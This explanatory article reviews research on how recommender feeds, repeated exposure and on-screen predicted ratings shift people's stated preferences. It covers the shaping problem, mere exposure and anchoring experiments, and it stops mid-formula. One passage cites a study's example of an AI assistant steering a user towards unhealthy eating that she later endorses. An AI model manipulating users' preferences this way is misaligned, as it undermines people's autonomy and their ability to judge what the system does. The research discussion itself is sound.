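# How repeated exposure changes what people say they want to see

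## Stated, revealed and reflective preferences, and how an answer can change

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the posts, videos, articles or films a person sees. Most large platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, meaning the chance that the person will click, comment, share or keep watching. Many also ask users questions, such as whether a post was worth their time, and rank partly by the answers. This is meant to correct what clicks get wrong about people's preferences. It works only if the answers do not simply follow whatever the system has been showing. Experiments in psychology, economics and computer science give some idea of how much exposure changes people's answers.

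### Why services ask

The case for asking users what they want is that their behaviour does not always show it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a platform with a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have hoped that someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a forward-looking self, and the forward-looking self's values count as the user's actual preferences. After each item, the impulsive self continues to the next with probability *p*, whatever the forward-looking self wants. The forward-looking self still gets value from a further item with probability *q*. A rise in either probability makes visits longer, but a rise in *q* leaves the user better off, while a rise in *p* may leave her wishing she had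 left. A platform that observes only the length of visits cannot tell these cases apart, even if its only aim is to make its users happy.

There is evidence of a gap between what people click on and what they say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that the site's engagement-based ranking chose for them. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment with 6,488 participants, fitting recommendations to either people's actual preferences or their ideal ones. The ideal version drew somewhat fewer clicks, but people felt better off with it and thought their time was better spent.

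People also know things about their own taste that no log of behaviour contains. In *You Know What You Will Like*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) studied guesses that members of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site, made about films they had not seen. In 551 cases, the member later rated the film. The guesses correlated 0.69 with the later ratings (1 would be a perfect match), compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained. The trained recommenders were statistically indistinguishable from the members only at ranking each member's films.

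Members left 98.8% of the prompts unanswered, though. Platforms fill such gaps by training models to predict what each user would have said. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop with staff from seven platforms, five of which already used surveys about single items. One platform put the typical correlation between its predicted answers and the real ones at about 0.2. A feed that ranks by survey therefore relies mostly on predicted answers, and a correlation of 0.2 means those predictions are weak.

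### Three kinds of preference

A revealed preference is what a person's behaviour, such as clicks or viewing time, suggests she wants. A stated preference is what she says she likes or wants when asked. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, credit the term "revealed" to the economist Paul Samuelson in 1938 and "stated" to Kroes and Sheldon in 1988. The two kinds of preference often agree. For 77% of the 698 news readers in *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026), the category they clicked most was among the interests they had named, although those interests missed much of the variety in their clicks. Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, interviewed 20 young Americans who wanted high-quality news but engaged with low-quality posts. The researchers excluded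 people who showed no such gap, so their interviews don't establish how common it is.

A reflective preference, or considered judgment, is what a person says she wants after stepping back to think. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) reserve the term for wishes that emerge as users weigh their goals, their values and how they want a feed to shape their time, as opposed to wishes they can state on demand. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) use the term "guilty pleasure" for cases such as a film that someone enjoys but wishes she did not. She might watch it to the end, give it four stars, and on reflection ask for fewer films like it. Answers given on reflection can change too. In a ten-day trial with 15 YouTube Shorts viewers, those whose software prompted them to reflect refined their written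 preferences 11.5 times on average, against 0.14 times for the others. Some of those refinements may have clarified an old wish rather than recorded a new one.

### The shaping problem

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) models the value a user gets from an item she picks as the product *u* · *x*, where *u* lists the weights she gives to different features of content and *x* describes the item. Suppose an item consists purely of celebrity news, and her weight on celebrity news rises from 3 to 4. The item's value to her rises by a third, although the item is the same. Ordinary engagement measures don't penalize the change in *u*, so a recommender that completely overwrote a user's preferences would count as a success as long as she stayed engaged.

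They propose scoring the chosen items twice, once with the weights the user developed under the recommender and once with the weights she would have developed without it, and treating a large difference as a warning. Nobody can observe the second set of weights, so they approximate it by simulating how her preferences would drift under a feed of random items. They tested the method only on simulated users, and noted that nobody had yet measured how much unwanted influence occurs in practice.

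Surveys let a user say that she watched too much, but her answer depends on her preferences at the time. If exposure to the feed has changed those preferences, the survey is not independent of the feed that the platform wants to use it to correct. This is the shaping problem, in which a feed changes the preferences by which people judge it. A platform that tunes its ranking to survey answers can raise its score by finding better content or by showing so much of one kind that people come to rate that kind higher, and it cannot tell from the score which happened.

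Elicitation, meaning any procedure for getting people to state a preference, also influences the answer. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) draw on decision research in which people construct their preferences when asked, so the result depends on whether they choose, rate or price the options. They conclude that asking is itself an intervention. The user's later verdict doesn't settle what they want either, because influence can shape that verdict too. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) describes an AI assistant that leads a user towards eating unhealthy food without guilt, and she endorses the influence afterwards. The paper suggests that once preferences change, there may be no definitive notion of the best policy.

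### Four places where an answer can move

How much the shaping problem matters depends on what exactly has moved. Chen and colleagues write a member's rating of a film as a sum:

*y* = *q* + *μ* + *τ* + *ε*

Here *q* is the film's appeal to everyone, *μ* is how generously this member uses the scale, *τ* is the personal match between member and film, and *ε* is noise, including mood, company and the imprecision of turning an experience into stars. In this formula, only *ε* varies from one evening to the next. Months of exposure could also change *μ*, *τ* and what the member knows when answering. An answer can therefore change at four layers: the report, the information behind it, the taste, and the standard of judgment.

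At the report layer, a person's answer changes while the opinion behind it stays the same. The review *Self-reports* finds that wording, format and context strongly influence what people say about their behaviour and attitudes. Platform staff told Cunningham and colleagues that users often answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger other people, and that it is hard to get anything but a 4 or a 5 on five-point scales. A number on the screen can also act as an anchor, pulling a person's rating towards it, and feeding such ratings back into the recommender results in preference pollution. Mood is harder to allow for because it can shift answers in either direction. In one experiment described in *The Arithmetic of Emotion*, people sat in a pleasant or an unpleasant room and then rated their lives and their housing. Those in the pleasant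 room were in a better mood and rated their lives higher, but their housing lower, than those in the unpleasant room.

At the information layer, a person's answer changes because they have learned what the content is like. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment with more than 1,000 MovieLens users. The researchers took the 750 films the site ranked highest for each user and randomly divided them into three groups. The site could recommend films in the first group, the researchers asked users about films in the second, and the third was a control. Over six months, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Asking about a film raised that figure by 0.2 percentage points, and recommending it raised it by 1.8 points. When users had been unsure about a film, a recommendation made them surer and moved their expected rating towards the site's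 prediction. All of this could happen without a change in what users enjoy. Some of it may be anchoring, since the site displays its predicted ratings.

A person's taste changes when they enjoy the thing itself more or less than before. Repeated exposure can increase enjoyment without any reward, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect, or dull the response, which they call habituation.

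The standard of judgment is the least familiar layer, and most of the research on it comes from medicine and education. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021), in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes*, trace the term "response shift" to a 1979 study of a programme meant to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they called the programme beneficial. The researchers' explanation was that participants' internal standard for dogmatism had changed. Vanier and colleagues give the example of a patient who rates her back pain 5 out of 10, where 10 is the worst pain imaginable. After renal colic teaches her what terrible pain is, she rates the same back pain 3.

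Vanier and colleagues define response shift as an observed change that a change in the thing measured does not fully explain. Formally, other variables, such as adaptation to an illness, help predict the observed change even when the true change is known. The cause may be a recalibrated scale, a new ranking of what matters, or a new idea of what the question is about. For example, a user might once have taken "worth your time" to mean informative and now take it to mean relaxing. They treat framing and anchoring as rival explanations to rule out, which is why the report and the standard are separate layers here. *Response shifting*, a synthesis of 14 interview-based and mixed studies, links recalibration to comparisons with one's own earlier health or with people in poorer health. In a feed, users could be comparing each clip with the ones around it.

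### One user, two ratings

Suppose a user rates celebrity clips 3 out of 5 in January and 4 out of 5 in March, after her feed showed her many of them over the winter. Her rating may have risen because the clips improved. To rule this out, the March question should ask about clips that other people rate no higher than the January ones.

Her answer may have changed while her preference stayed the same. In March, the question may have been worded differently, the clip may have been shown with its average rating of 4.3, or she may have been in a good mood. If so, the extra point should disappear when the service asks her again on several ordinary days, using January's wording and showing no average rating.

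She may instead have learned what the category contains. In January she thought celebrity clips were gossip, and by March she knew that many were interviews with musicians she likes. If so, she would already have given a 4 in January to an interview she had watched to the end, and an accurate description of the category would have raised her rating of it at once, without weeks of repetition.

If her taste changed, she now enjoys some clips more than she did in January, though she already knew then what they would contain. She rates them higher right after watching, and she starts to pick a celebrity clip over a cooking clip she used to like just as much.

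If her standard changed, she enjoys celebrity clips as much as before, but the rest of the feed has grown duller and an average clip now counts as good. Her ratings of old cooking and sports clips should then rise too, while her choices between cooking and celebrity clips stay the same. The choices are better evidence than the ratings because she may have started judging each celebrity clip as "good for a celebrity clip". Her ratings of cooking clips would then be uninformative, but a choice between two clips doesn't depend on a rating scale.

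Health researchers would also give her a then-test, in which she rates again in March how much she enjoyed the clips in January. If she now says 4, both ratings made by her March standard are 4, and the apparent gain disappears. The test relies on memory, and people who expect to have changed, or to have stayed the same, reconstruct the past to fit. Fixed reference clips avoid that problem, but *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that ratings of hypothetical cases outside people's experience can change for irrelevant reasons, so the clips should be of a familiar kind. One person's extra point proves little, because several layers can change at once and people rate the same film differently on different occasions. Separating the explanations requires averages over many people.

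### What good evidence needs

People watch what they expect to like, so those who have seen the most celebrity clips will rate them highly even if exposure has no effect. Researchers therefore have to randomize who sees what. Aridor and colleagues randomized film by film within each person's list, so that generous and stingy raters could not end up on different sides of the comparison. Researchers equally need a comparison with unseen items or unexposed people, because an awards season between January and March, for example, could raise everyone's interest in celebrities.

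Waiting before asking the question helps to separate a lasting change from a passing mood or a number still fresh in the mind. *Incidental exposure to hedonic and healthy food features affects food preferences* asked about food preferences one day after the exposure and included an unexposed group. It also checked whether people had tried to please the experimenters. *The Effects of Demand Characteristics on Research Participant Behaviours in Non-Laboratory Settings* recounts how the psychologist Martin Orne noticed this tendency in volunteers, who played the "good subject" out of respect for science. When the food study asked people whether they had responded as the experimenters wished, the median answer was 0 on a scale from 0 to 6, with no difference between the exposed and unexposed groups. That check depends on people noticing the tendency and admitting to it. *No Evidence of Experimenter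 Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* tested for it more directly and found that revealing the hypothesis to experienced online participants had no detectable effect on their behaviour. Earlier work had found such effects consistently only in small, in-person student samples and with very strong cues, so they are more of a concern for old laboratory studies than for large online ones.

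To compare experiments that use different scales, researchers divide the difference between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread. The result is the standardised effect size, *d*. If ratings have a standard deviation of one star, and exposed people average 3.2 while unexposed people average 3.0, then *d* is 0.2, which researchers usually call small. With bell-shaped scores, about 58% of the exposed group would then score above the unexposed average, compared with 50% if there were no effect. An experiment needs roughly 390 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting a *d* of 0.2, and about 6,300 in each for the same chance of detecting a *d* of 0.05.

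Cunningham and colleagues report that significant changes to ranking have typically moved broad outcomes such as well-being and polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over six weeks. Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), in *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures*, reviewed 150 studies and found that most median effects of a change in respondents' standards were between 0.20 and 0.30, although only 16% of the 4,868 effects tested showed any response shift. Those figures come from health research and can't be assumed to hold for feeds. But if a feed shifted its users' standards by even a quarter as much, the shift could hide the entire effect of a ranking change or make it look as if there had been one when there was none.

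## Liking after repeated exposure: pictures, music and advertisements

In the early 1900s, psychologists were already testing whether repetition raises liking, but most research on this mere exposure effect came after 1968 and used material that people had little reason to like or dislike. Such material makes the effect easier to isolate but the results harder to apply to a feed.

### Zajonc's experiments

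Zajonc (1968), in *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure*, showed 72 people invented seven-letter words on cards, for about two seconds at a time, and had them pronounce each word. Some words appeared once, others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. He then told them the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good. They also rated two words they had never seen. Across the group, each word was used equally often at each frequency, so a few pleasant-sounding words could not explain the results.

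He repeated the experiment with Chinese-like characters, which people only looked at, and with yearbook photographs of men. For the photographs, he asked people how much they might like each man. In all three experiments, the average answer for unseen items was just below the neutral point of 3, and the average after 25 exposures was above it.

| Material | Never seen | Seen 25 times | Items with higher ratings after more exposure |
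|---|---|---|---|
| Invented words | 2.56 | 3.61 | 12 of 12 |
| Chinese-like characters | 2.67 | 3.78 | 11 of 12 |
| Photographs of men | 2.79 | 3.61 | 9 of 12 |

Only the photograph experiment measured liking. Repeated exposure probably changes a person's guess about what a foreign word means more easily than it changes what they like, because they have almost nothing else to base the guess on.

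Zajonc found that people's ratings rose with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to five adds as much as going from five to 25. This could explain why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more encounters add only 1% to the total for someone who has met a word a thousand times. If feeds work the same way, repetition should change a user's ratings of an unfamiliar kind of clip far more than her ratings of a kind she has watched for years.

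### Where liking stops rising

People tire of things, which a logarithmic curve doesn't capture because it never turns down. Bornstein (1989), in *Exposure and Affect*, reviewed two decades of experiments and found that the size of the effect depended on several factors, including the type of material. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner (2004), in *Liking and Memory for Musical Stimuli as a Function of Exposure*, summarise his findings. The effect was stronger when items were complex, when exposures were brief, when several items were mixed together, and when some time passed before people gave their ratings. Gains often levelled off after about ten exposures.

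Montoya, Horton and colleagues (2017), in *A re-examination of the mere exposure effect*, estimated 268 curves from 81 articles. The overall pattern fitted an inverted U, in which liking rises, slows and then falls. The simplest formula for such a curve is

*L* = *a* + *bn* − *cn*²

Here *L* is liking after *n* exposures, *a* is liking for an unseen item, *b* is the initial gain per exposure, and *c* measures how quickly repetition reduces that gain. Liking peaks at *n* = *b*/(2*c*). With *a* = 3, *b* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.002, for example, the rating peaks at 4.25 after 25 exposures and returns to 3 after 50. An experiment that stopped at 20 exposures would show only a rise. Fitting the formula to a curve that flattens without falling would also give positive values for *b* and *c*, so those values alone don't prove that liking eventually falls.

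Montoya and colleagues found the inverted U for all visual material but not for sounds. It appeared with exposures shorter than ten seconds or longer than a minute, and when people gave their ratings after seeing everything. It also appeared whether researchers repeated a single item or mixed several.

The number of exposures at which liking peaks varies across studies and materials. In one set of experiments that Szpunar and colleagues review, liking for reproductions of artworks peaked at five exposures, while liking for photographs of men and for nonsense syllables showed no decline. Other researchers found no decline after 80 exposures or more. *Headlines win elections*, a study of fictitious news media and voting, puts reliable gains at about ten presentations and reversals, for some kinds of material, at 30 or more. A platform therefore couldn't protect its surveys by capping repetition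 at the same number for all content.

*Aesthetic Processing Differences Between Representational and Defamiliarized Photographic Images* reports that studies that ask for a judgment at every viewing tend to find falling ratings, while studies that show the images first and ask later tend to find rising ones. The paper suggests that the two tasks may measure different things. If so, a survey after every clip in a feed could detect boredom, while a survey a week later could detect increased liking for the same feed.

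### Music heard closely and in the background

Attention also changes how repeated exposure affects liking. Szpunar and colleagues played 40 students 15-second excerpts of orchestral music 2, 8 or 32 times each in a single session. Half the students had to name the lead instrument each time. The others heard the music quietly in the left ear while a story played in the right, and had to press buttons when the narrator said certain words. All the students then rated these excerpts and some new ones from 1 to 7.

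Attentive listeners' liking rose up to eight hearings and then fell. After 32 hearings, they liked an excerpt no more than music they had never heard. Their highest average rating was 1.15 points above their lowest. Background listeners' ratings were still rising at 32 hearings. When plain sequences of piano tones replaced real music, attentive listeners' ratings did not change even after 64 hearings, while background listeners' ratings still rose slightly.

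This difference may explain why Montoya and colleagues found no inverted U for sounds. If some experiments used close listening and others background listening, falls in liking in the first group would partly cancel rises in the second. Similarly, a user who watches every clip in a feed closely may tire of a genre, while one who leaves similar clips running as she cooks may grow to like it, even if their viewing times are the same.

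People don't usually hear the same excerpt 32 times in one sitting, though. In *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, Madison and Schiölde (2017) had 15 adults listen to 40 instrumental excerpts once a day for about four weeks, mostly while they did chores, drove or worked. Liking rose steadily over 28 hearings for both simple and complex music. Four participants showed a weak decline towards the end, but none of these declines was statistically reliable. Madison and Schiölde argue that earlier studies found boredom because they used unnatural conditions, such as short or synthetic pieces that people heard repeatedly in one session.

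Their own study did not include unheard music for comparison at the end, so a general rise in ratings would have looked like an effect of repetition. The participants were also unusually keen on music, and one of the researchers had recruited them through her acquaintances. *Listen, Learn, Like! Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Involved in the Mere Exposure Effect* did include unheard melodies. People preferred melodies they had heard 32 times to unheard ones, but two or eight hearings made no reliable difference.

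### Why repetition raises liking

Psychologists disagree about why people come to like what they see repeatedly, and their explanations have different implications for a feed. Zajonc suggested that anything new causes people and animals some alarm, and that their attitude towards it improves as the alarm fades over later encounters, provided nothing bad follows. He tested part of this by measuring skin conductance, a sign of arousal, while people looked at his invented words. The response shrank with repetition and levelled off after seven or eight exposures. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still produced a full response, so people had not just got used to the experiment. *Stimulus Threat and Exposure Context Modulate the Effect of Mere Exposure* cites further evidence that repeated exposure has an especially strong effect on liking in anxious people.

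Wariness could also explain why people look longest at things they don't especially like. Zajonc describes work by Harrison, who measured how much one group of people explored various words, characters and faces, and how much another group liked them. The items the first group explored more tended to be liked less by the second, with correlations between −0.60 and −0.69. Zajonc's interpretation is that people examine new things to find out whether they are dangerous. Clicking on something unfamiliar or looking at it for a long time may therefore be a poor sign of liking it.

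If liking rises mainly because wariness fades, it should rise most for unfamiliar presenters or genres, and mostly in the first few encounters. Content that never made anyone uneasy should gain little. To explain why liking later falls, the two-factor model of the psychologists Berlyne and Stang adds boredom, which grows with repetition until it outweighs the benefit of feeling safe.

Another explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in. Seeing an item once makes it easier to process the next time, but the person may not know why. When asked how much she likes the item, she mistakes the ease for liking. The same mistake can affect other judgments. Szpunar and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged familiar items to be brighter when asked about brightness, and darker when asked about darkness.

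Such a mistake should be easier to make when people don't remember the earlier exposures. In an experiment by Kunst-Wilson and Zajonc, people saw each polygon five times, for a thousandth of a second each time. They later preferred the old polygon to a new one in 60% of pairs, although they recognised it only 48% of the time, no better than chance. But in *Exposure Is Not Enough*, de Zilva, Vu and colleagues (2013) used a different technique to hide images from awareness, checked on every trial that it had worked, and found that liking rose only for images people had consciously seen. The background listeners in the orchestral experiment also recognised the music better as they came to like it more.

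The results in *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014) are another problem for the idea that people mistake familiarity for liking. Students saw two sets of letters equally often but had to keep one set in mind to do a task. They later preferred that set, with an effect of *d* = 0.34 when they chose the more attractive letter from each pair. Keeping letters in mind should help people remember having seen them, which should make the mistake less likely.

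If fluency affects ratings in a feed, it would raise answers to "was this worth your time?" as well as to "did you like this?", so a better survey question won't remove the effect. Telling users how often they had already seen similar posts should reduce it.

Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) argue in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure* that how much people like an item depends on how often it appears compared with the items around it. They say an item that appears more often than the others stands out, and people like things that stand out. They compared earlier experiments in which people saw some Chinese characters nine times. On a scale from −3 to 3, the average rating of those characters was 0.77 when others appeared three times, 0.20 when others appeared 81 times, and −0.02 when others appeared 243 times. Because these figures came from separate experiments, Mrkva and Van Boven also ran a single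 experiment that varied how often both the item and the others appeared. When an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the others appeared fewer than nine times, and the absolute count had no significant effect.

Bornstein's review supports this account in part. Mrkva and Van Boven report that he found a moderate effect when researchers mixed several items and no significant effect when they showed a single item, which had nothing to stand out from. Montoya and colleagues found an inverted U in both cases, which is harder to explain. Bornstein may have missed an effect of single items if early gains and later losses in liking cancelled out in his averages.

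If liking depends on relative exposure, the mix of a feed matters more than its length. A user's ratings should hardly change if a platform doubles both the celebrity clips and the cooking clips she sees. If it instead halves only the cooking clips, she should like the celebrity clips more, even though she sees no more of them than before. Mrkva and Van Boven also expect items that stand out to get more extreme ratings, which would limit or cancel the gain for clips she dislikes.

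### Products and advertisements

Some experiments used material closer to what people see in a feed. Zajonc describes a 1963 study in which Becknell, Wilson and Baird showed women slides of nonsense syllables between one and ten times, mixed with slides of landscapes and advertisements. The women then chose between boxes of nylon stockings with the syllables as brand names, and tended to pick the brand they had seen more often. Because they chose instead of giving ratings, a change in how they used a rating scale can't explain the result.

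In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022) turn findings like these into equations for simulating recommender systems. They single out an experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield in which people repeatedly saw pictures of fictitious but plausible products, such as a smoke filter, in different proportions. Each additional exposure raised their ratings of how attractive the proportions were by about 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but by only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was. A gain of 0.2 points per exposure can't continue for long, because 30 exposures would take a rating from the bottom of the scale to the top.

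Curmei and colleagues report similar findings for banner advertisements and pictures of fashion designs. Banners are perhaps the most like the posts users scroll past. If those posts have the same effect, a platform that records only what users click will underestimate how much its feed influences their ratings.

### Enjoyment that fades

Habituation can lower enjoyment within a minute. Curmei and colleagues compile several measurements of this effect on 100-point scales. In an experiment by Nelson and Meyvis, enjoyment of a song fell by 15 points between ten seconds and one minute in. Chugani, Irwin and Redden had people look at paintings three times for 15 seconds, and their happiness with a painting fell by about 12 points. Ratings of pictures from an image search fell by between 1.75 and 7.75 points over six viewings of ten seconds each. Students who chose a sticker and put it on an everyday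 object were 4.5 points less happy with it three days later.

These falls are large for such short periods. By comparison, the one-point gains in Zajonc's experiments took up to 25 exposures and correspond to about 17 points on a 100-point scale. But a drop during a song doesn't show that a listener will like it less the next day. Madison and Schiölde's participants heard each excerpt once a day, and their liking rose. A platform that asks users about a clip in the middle of a long session may therefore record a temporary dip in liking.

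A feed is more likely to show many clips of the same kind than one clip 30 times, so it matters whether boredom with one item spreads to similar ones. *Changing the Tune* gives some evidence that it does. As people heard more music expressing one emotion, they liked music with that emotion less, while their liking for music with a contrasting emotion showed no trend. After eight presentations, they clearly preferred the contrasting music.

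Gains in liking can also spread to other items. Kirby cites experiments by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc in which repeated exposure raised people's liking for new items similar to those they had seen, and even for some dissimilar ones. A long run of celebrity clips could therefore raise or lower ratings of new celebrity clips.

### Repeated viewing of poor paintings

In a 2003 study, the psychologist James Cutting found that people tended to prefer the Impressionist paintings that books reproduce most often. During a lecture course, he briefly showed students the less familiar paintings several times, without comment. Afterwards, these students were less inclined to prefer the often-reproduced paintings than students who had not been shown the less familiar ones. This suggests that famous paintings owe some of their popularity to repetition, although exposure can also give people a better idea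 of what they are judging.

In 2013, Meskin, Phelan, Moore and Kieran used a similar method with paintings by Thomas Kinkade, a commercially successful American artist whom critics rate poorly, and by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais. The students liked Kinkade's paintings less after seeing them repeatedly, but showed no comparable fall in liking for Millais's.

The students did not come to like Kinkade's paintings more, so exposure does not simply increase liking. They may have noticed flaws they had missed at first, which would make their later ratings better informed. Another possible explanation is boredom. *The Influence of Art Expertise and Training on Emotion and Preference Ratings* describes Stang's view that people learn simple images faster and may get bored with them sooner. Or the paintings may have come to stand out more in the students' minds, so that a mild dislike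 became stronger.

Other studies show that how much people like something at first affects what repetition does, even when there is little to discover. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, found that repetition made neutral and mildly pleasant smells more pleasant but had no effect on unpleasant or very pleasant ones. Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019), in *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, found that exposure lowered liking for negative images. They showed the images too briefly for people to notice them consciously, so people could hardly have been studying them for flaws.

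The Kinkade result shows that repetition doesn't always raise liking, but it doesn't show that repetition improved the students' judgment. Better evidence of that would be if students could name more flaws after repeated viewing, or if their ratings fell at once when someone pointed the flaws out. If users do learn about content through repeated exposure, a platform shouldn't try to remove every effect of exposure from its surveys, because doing so would also remove what users had learned.

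### From short sessions to a feed

The mere exposure effect doesn't always appear. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues (2022) showed younger and older adults 24 faces, some more often than others, according to The Psychologist, a British Psychological Society magazine. Five to ten minutes later, the adults rated how much they would like those people and 24 others. The researchers followed methods that had produced the effect in earlier studies, but found substantial evidence that repetition made no difference. *When Challenging Art Gets Liked* reports no effect for portraits either, in an experiment with 24 students. Kirby lists other failures and suspects that more may have gone unpublished.

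Most of the experiments that find an effect are short. Szpunar and colleagues' longest sessions took about 40 minutes, and people gave their ratings immediately afterwards. Such results show that exposure can change people's ratings, but not that the change lasts for months.

Researchers also choose neutral or meaningless material so that earlier experience won't interfere. Feed users already have likes and dislikes, and the results for familiar words and very pleasant smells suggest that exposure changes existing preferences less. In the experiments by Zajonc and by Szpunar and colleagues, the largest average differences were only a little over one point on a seven-point scale, for items that were mostly new to participants. A user's rating of a familiar kind of clip is likely to shift less.

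In these experiments, the researchers decided in advance how often each item would appear, whereas a feed changes what it shows in response to what users do. If a slight rise in liking leads a user to watch more of something, the feed may show her more of it, and her liking may rise again. If she gets bored and scrolls away, the feed may switch to something else before a survey can measure any change.

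## Film ratings that follow the rating shown on screen

Film and shopping sites often show a rating beside each item, either the average of other people's ratings or a prediction of the user's own. Seeing this number can change the rating a person gives, even without repeated exposure. This effect, called anchoring, is easier to study than the effect of repeated exposure because researchers can change the number without changing the film.

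### The MovieLens experiments

In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) studied anchoring among members of MovieLens, the film site that Aridor and colleagues later used. In the first of three experiments, members rated films they had rated before. They saw no prediction for some films, and for others they saw a "prediction" that was their own earlier rating, either unchanged or moved up or down by one point.

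According to *Explanations and Interface Variations* (Sami, 2009), a university lecture that covers the study, members repeated their earlier rating about 60% of the time. They repeated it more often when the screen showed an accurate prediction, and when the prediction had been raised or lowered, their ratings tended to move in the same direction. Some members changed a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse, according to *Good ratings gone bad*, a press release on the study from innovations-report. A single changed rating is weak evidence of influence, because about two in five changed anyway. The better evidence is that ratings tended to follow the predictions that the researchers had altered at random.

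In the second experiment, members rated films they had not rated before. A control group saw the site's real predictions, and others saw predictions that the researchers had raised or lowered. Members' ratings shifted towards the prediction they saw, whether or not it was accurate. The third experiment compared three rating scales. Members rated fairly consistently across them, although they gave more positive answers when they could choose only between like and dislike.

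Members also noticed when predictions were wrong, and were less satisfied with the system. Joseph Konstan, one of the researchers, concluded that a system that misleads its users can influence them somewhat in the short term but loses their trust in the long term. On average, ratings still moved toward the predictions shown, though the members who noticed the errors may not have been the ones whose ratings moved.

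The re-rating experiment does not rule out that people simply treat the rating shown on screen as a reminder, since someone who saw a film a year ago may not remember how much she liked it.

### Rating something just watched

Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ruled out that explanation in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011) by having people rate things they had only just seen. They published the work in a journal in 2013 as *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*

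In their first experiment, 206 people watched at least 20 minutes of the same episode of a little-known situation comedy and then rated it from 1 to 5 stars, with half stars allowed. A control group saw no prediction and gave an average of 3.22. Everyone else saw a screen with the rating that "our recommender system" predicted they would give. The researchers had invented this number, choosing at random whether each person saw 1.5 or 4.5. Some people saw it just before the episode, some just after, and some before the episode with a warning that the system was at an early stage and its prediction was tentative.

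For the second experiment, the researchers built a real recommender from the first group's ratings of 105 television shows. Each of 197 new participants watched a show they had not seen before, which the system predicted they would rate between 2.5 and 3.5. Some saw the real prediction, some saw one that was 1.5 points higher or lower, and the rest saw no prediction.

In the third experiment, 61 people rated 50 jokes so that the recommender could learn their taste. They then rated 40 more jokes, each shown with the recommender's predicted rating. The researchers left 10 of the predictions unchanged and moved the other 30 up or down by 0.5, 1 or 1.5 points.

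The table compares the ratings people gave when shown the highest prediction with those they gave when shown the lowest. The two predictions were three points apart in every experiment, so dividing the difference in ratings by three gives the shift per point of prediction.

| What people rated | People compared | Difference in average rating | Shift per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy episode, number before viewing | 60 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
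| Comedy episode, number after viewing | 57 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Comedy episode, tentative number before viewing | 60 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Various television shows, real predictions altered | 98 | 0.52 | 0.17 |
| Jokes, real predictions altered | 61 | 1.06 | 0.35 |

All of these differences were statistically reliable except the one for the tentative number. The standardised effect size was 0.71 when viewers saw the number before the comedy episode, and 0.53 for the various shows. In later work, the researchers report a shift of 0.35 per point on a five-star scale, but that figure comes from ratings of the jokes. The shift in the television experiments works out to about half to two-thirds of that.

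People also differed in how closely they followed the predictions they were shown. For each person in the joke experiment, the researchers calculated the correlation between the alteration and the response. The correlation averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87, so a few people moved slightly away from the predictions. Some of that spread is probably chance, since each person rated only 40 jokes with a prediction shown.

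In the second experiment, people who saw the unaltered prediction gave the same average rating as people who saw none. An accurate prediction could still influence individuals without changing the average, by pulling higher and lower ratings toward it. The joke experiment offers slight support for this. The gaps between ratings and predictions had a standard deviation of 0.97 when people saw accurate predictions and 1.07 when they saw none. The television ratings didn't show this narrowing.

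If ratings do bunch around the predictions shown on screen, a platform that checks its predictions against those ratings will overestimate its accuracy, because displaying the predictions caused part of the agreement.

### Preference pollution and missing ratings

The same group calls this effect "preference pollution" in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (2022). The term refers to a recommendation's effect on the preference a user states after consuming the item, when retailers, designers and users expect no such effect. A recommendation is supposed to influence which film someone watches, but not how she rates it afterwards.

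Adomavicius and colleagues distinguish pollution from unrepresentative data, which arises because people mostly rate what a service has shown them. Suppose a user would give 4 stars to each of 100 comedies and 2 stars to each of 100 westerns, so that her true average is 3. If she rates only the 50 comedies and 5 westerns that the service shows her, her average will be about 3.8, although every rating is correct.

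Statisticians can repair this if they know how likely each film was to get a rating. They divide each rating by that probability, a method called inverse propensity scoring:

estimated average = (1/*N*) × Σ (*r* / *p*)

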